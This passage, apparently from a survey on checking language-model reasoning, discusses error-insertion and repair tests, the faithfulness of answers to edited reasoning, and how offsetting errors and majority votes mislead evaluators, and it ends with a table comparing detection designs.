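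The opposite mistake is also possible, because an edit can make a model fail without introducing an error. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, and this lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change they tried. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Adding the word "Wait" after an insertion raised one model's recovery rate on logic problems by up to 11 percentage points. The wording of a correction can therefore affect the result of a repair test.

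Recovery is far less reliable in some small models. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) inserted one error at the start of solutions by Qwen3-4B. The model then solved between 19% and 24% of the problems, depending on its training, while the best versions solved 41% without an inserted error. Each test had only 100 problems, so the difference between 19% and 24% may be due to chance, but the gap to 41% is large enough to show that the model often carried the error forward. Von Recum and colleagues, by contrast, used only problems that every model had already solved, which favors recovery.

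A new answer may also not follow from the edited reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning into the outputs of twelve open models and classified 49.7% of the results as unfaithful, mainly because the reasoning, explanation and answer did not support the same conclusion. The study also counts a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the inserted flaw and returns to its original conclusion, because the insertion changed nothing. The figure therefore does not measure how often answers ignore the reasoning.

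These results suggest that the method should depend on the question. To check whether one particular solution contains offsetting errors, the evaluator should write the affected step themselves, keeping the remaining error in place. In the sum, they would write "102 + 48 = 140" and recompute anything that follows. To measure how often a model makes both errors, the evaluator has to have the model write the steps again many times.

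In the second case, a majority vote can hide the cancellation. Suppose the model drops the carry in 30% of its attempts and otherwise adds correctly. After the evaluator corrects the product, 30% of the continuations end in 140 and 70% in 150. With eight continuations, at least five are right about 81% of the time, so an evaluator using the vote would usually conclude that the remaining error has no effect. The evaluator should instead count how often the predicted wrong answer, 140, appears. For comparison, they should also continue the original text both unchanged and with a harmless change of wording.

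### Comparing the designs

None of these designs finds every kind of error, and some take more work or computation than others. Varying the inputs takes little work once somebody has written a template, and Yao and colleagues needed only about 430 questions in total. Gull and colleagues' reference values took fifteen experts and six rounds of review, but most of the checking afterwards is automatic. The repair test takes little computation for a program and much more for a model's reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues generated about 1.5 million continuations for the mathematics problems alone, and inserting a wrong step made most models' reasoning 9–32% longer.

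| Design | Offsetting errors | Absorbed error | Unused error | Wrong rule that fits the input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied inputs | Found if a variant stops the cancellation | Found if a variant stops the absorption | Missed | Found if the rule fails on a variant | Templates and extra runs |
| Intermediate values | Found if a checked value lies between the errors | Found if a checked value comes before the absorption | Usually missed | Missed if the values are right | Expert-written reference solutions |
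| Recalculating displayed arithmetic | Found if either error is a displayed miscalculation | Found if it is a displayed miscalculation | Found if it is a displayed miscalculation | Missed if the arithmetic is right | Very low |
| Second implementation or outside data | Found if it separates the errors or comes with new inputs | Found only with new inputs | Missed | Found only with new inputs | Building or obtaining an independent source |
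| Formal checking of each step | Found if the translation keeps the errors | Found if the translation keeps the error | Found if the translation includes the step | Found if the translation keeps the rule | Translation, computing and a check of the theorem |
| Repair test | Confirmed once both errors are known | Output stays right | Output stays right | Output stays right | Locating the errors and at least four runs |
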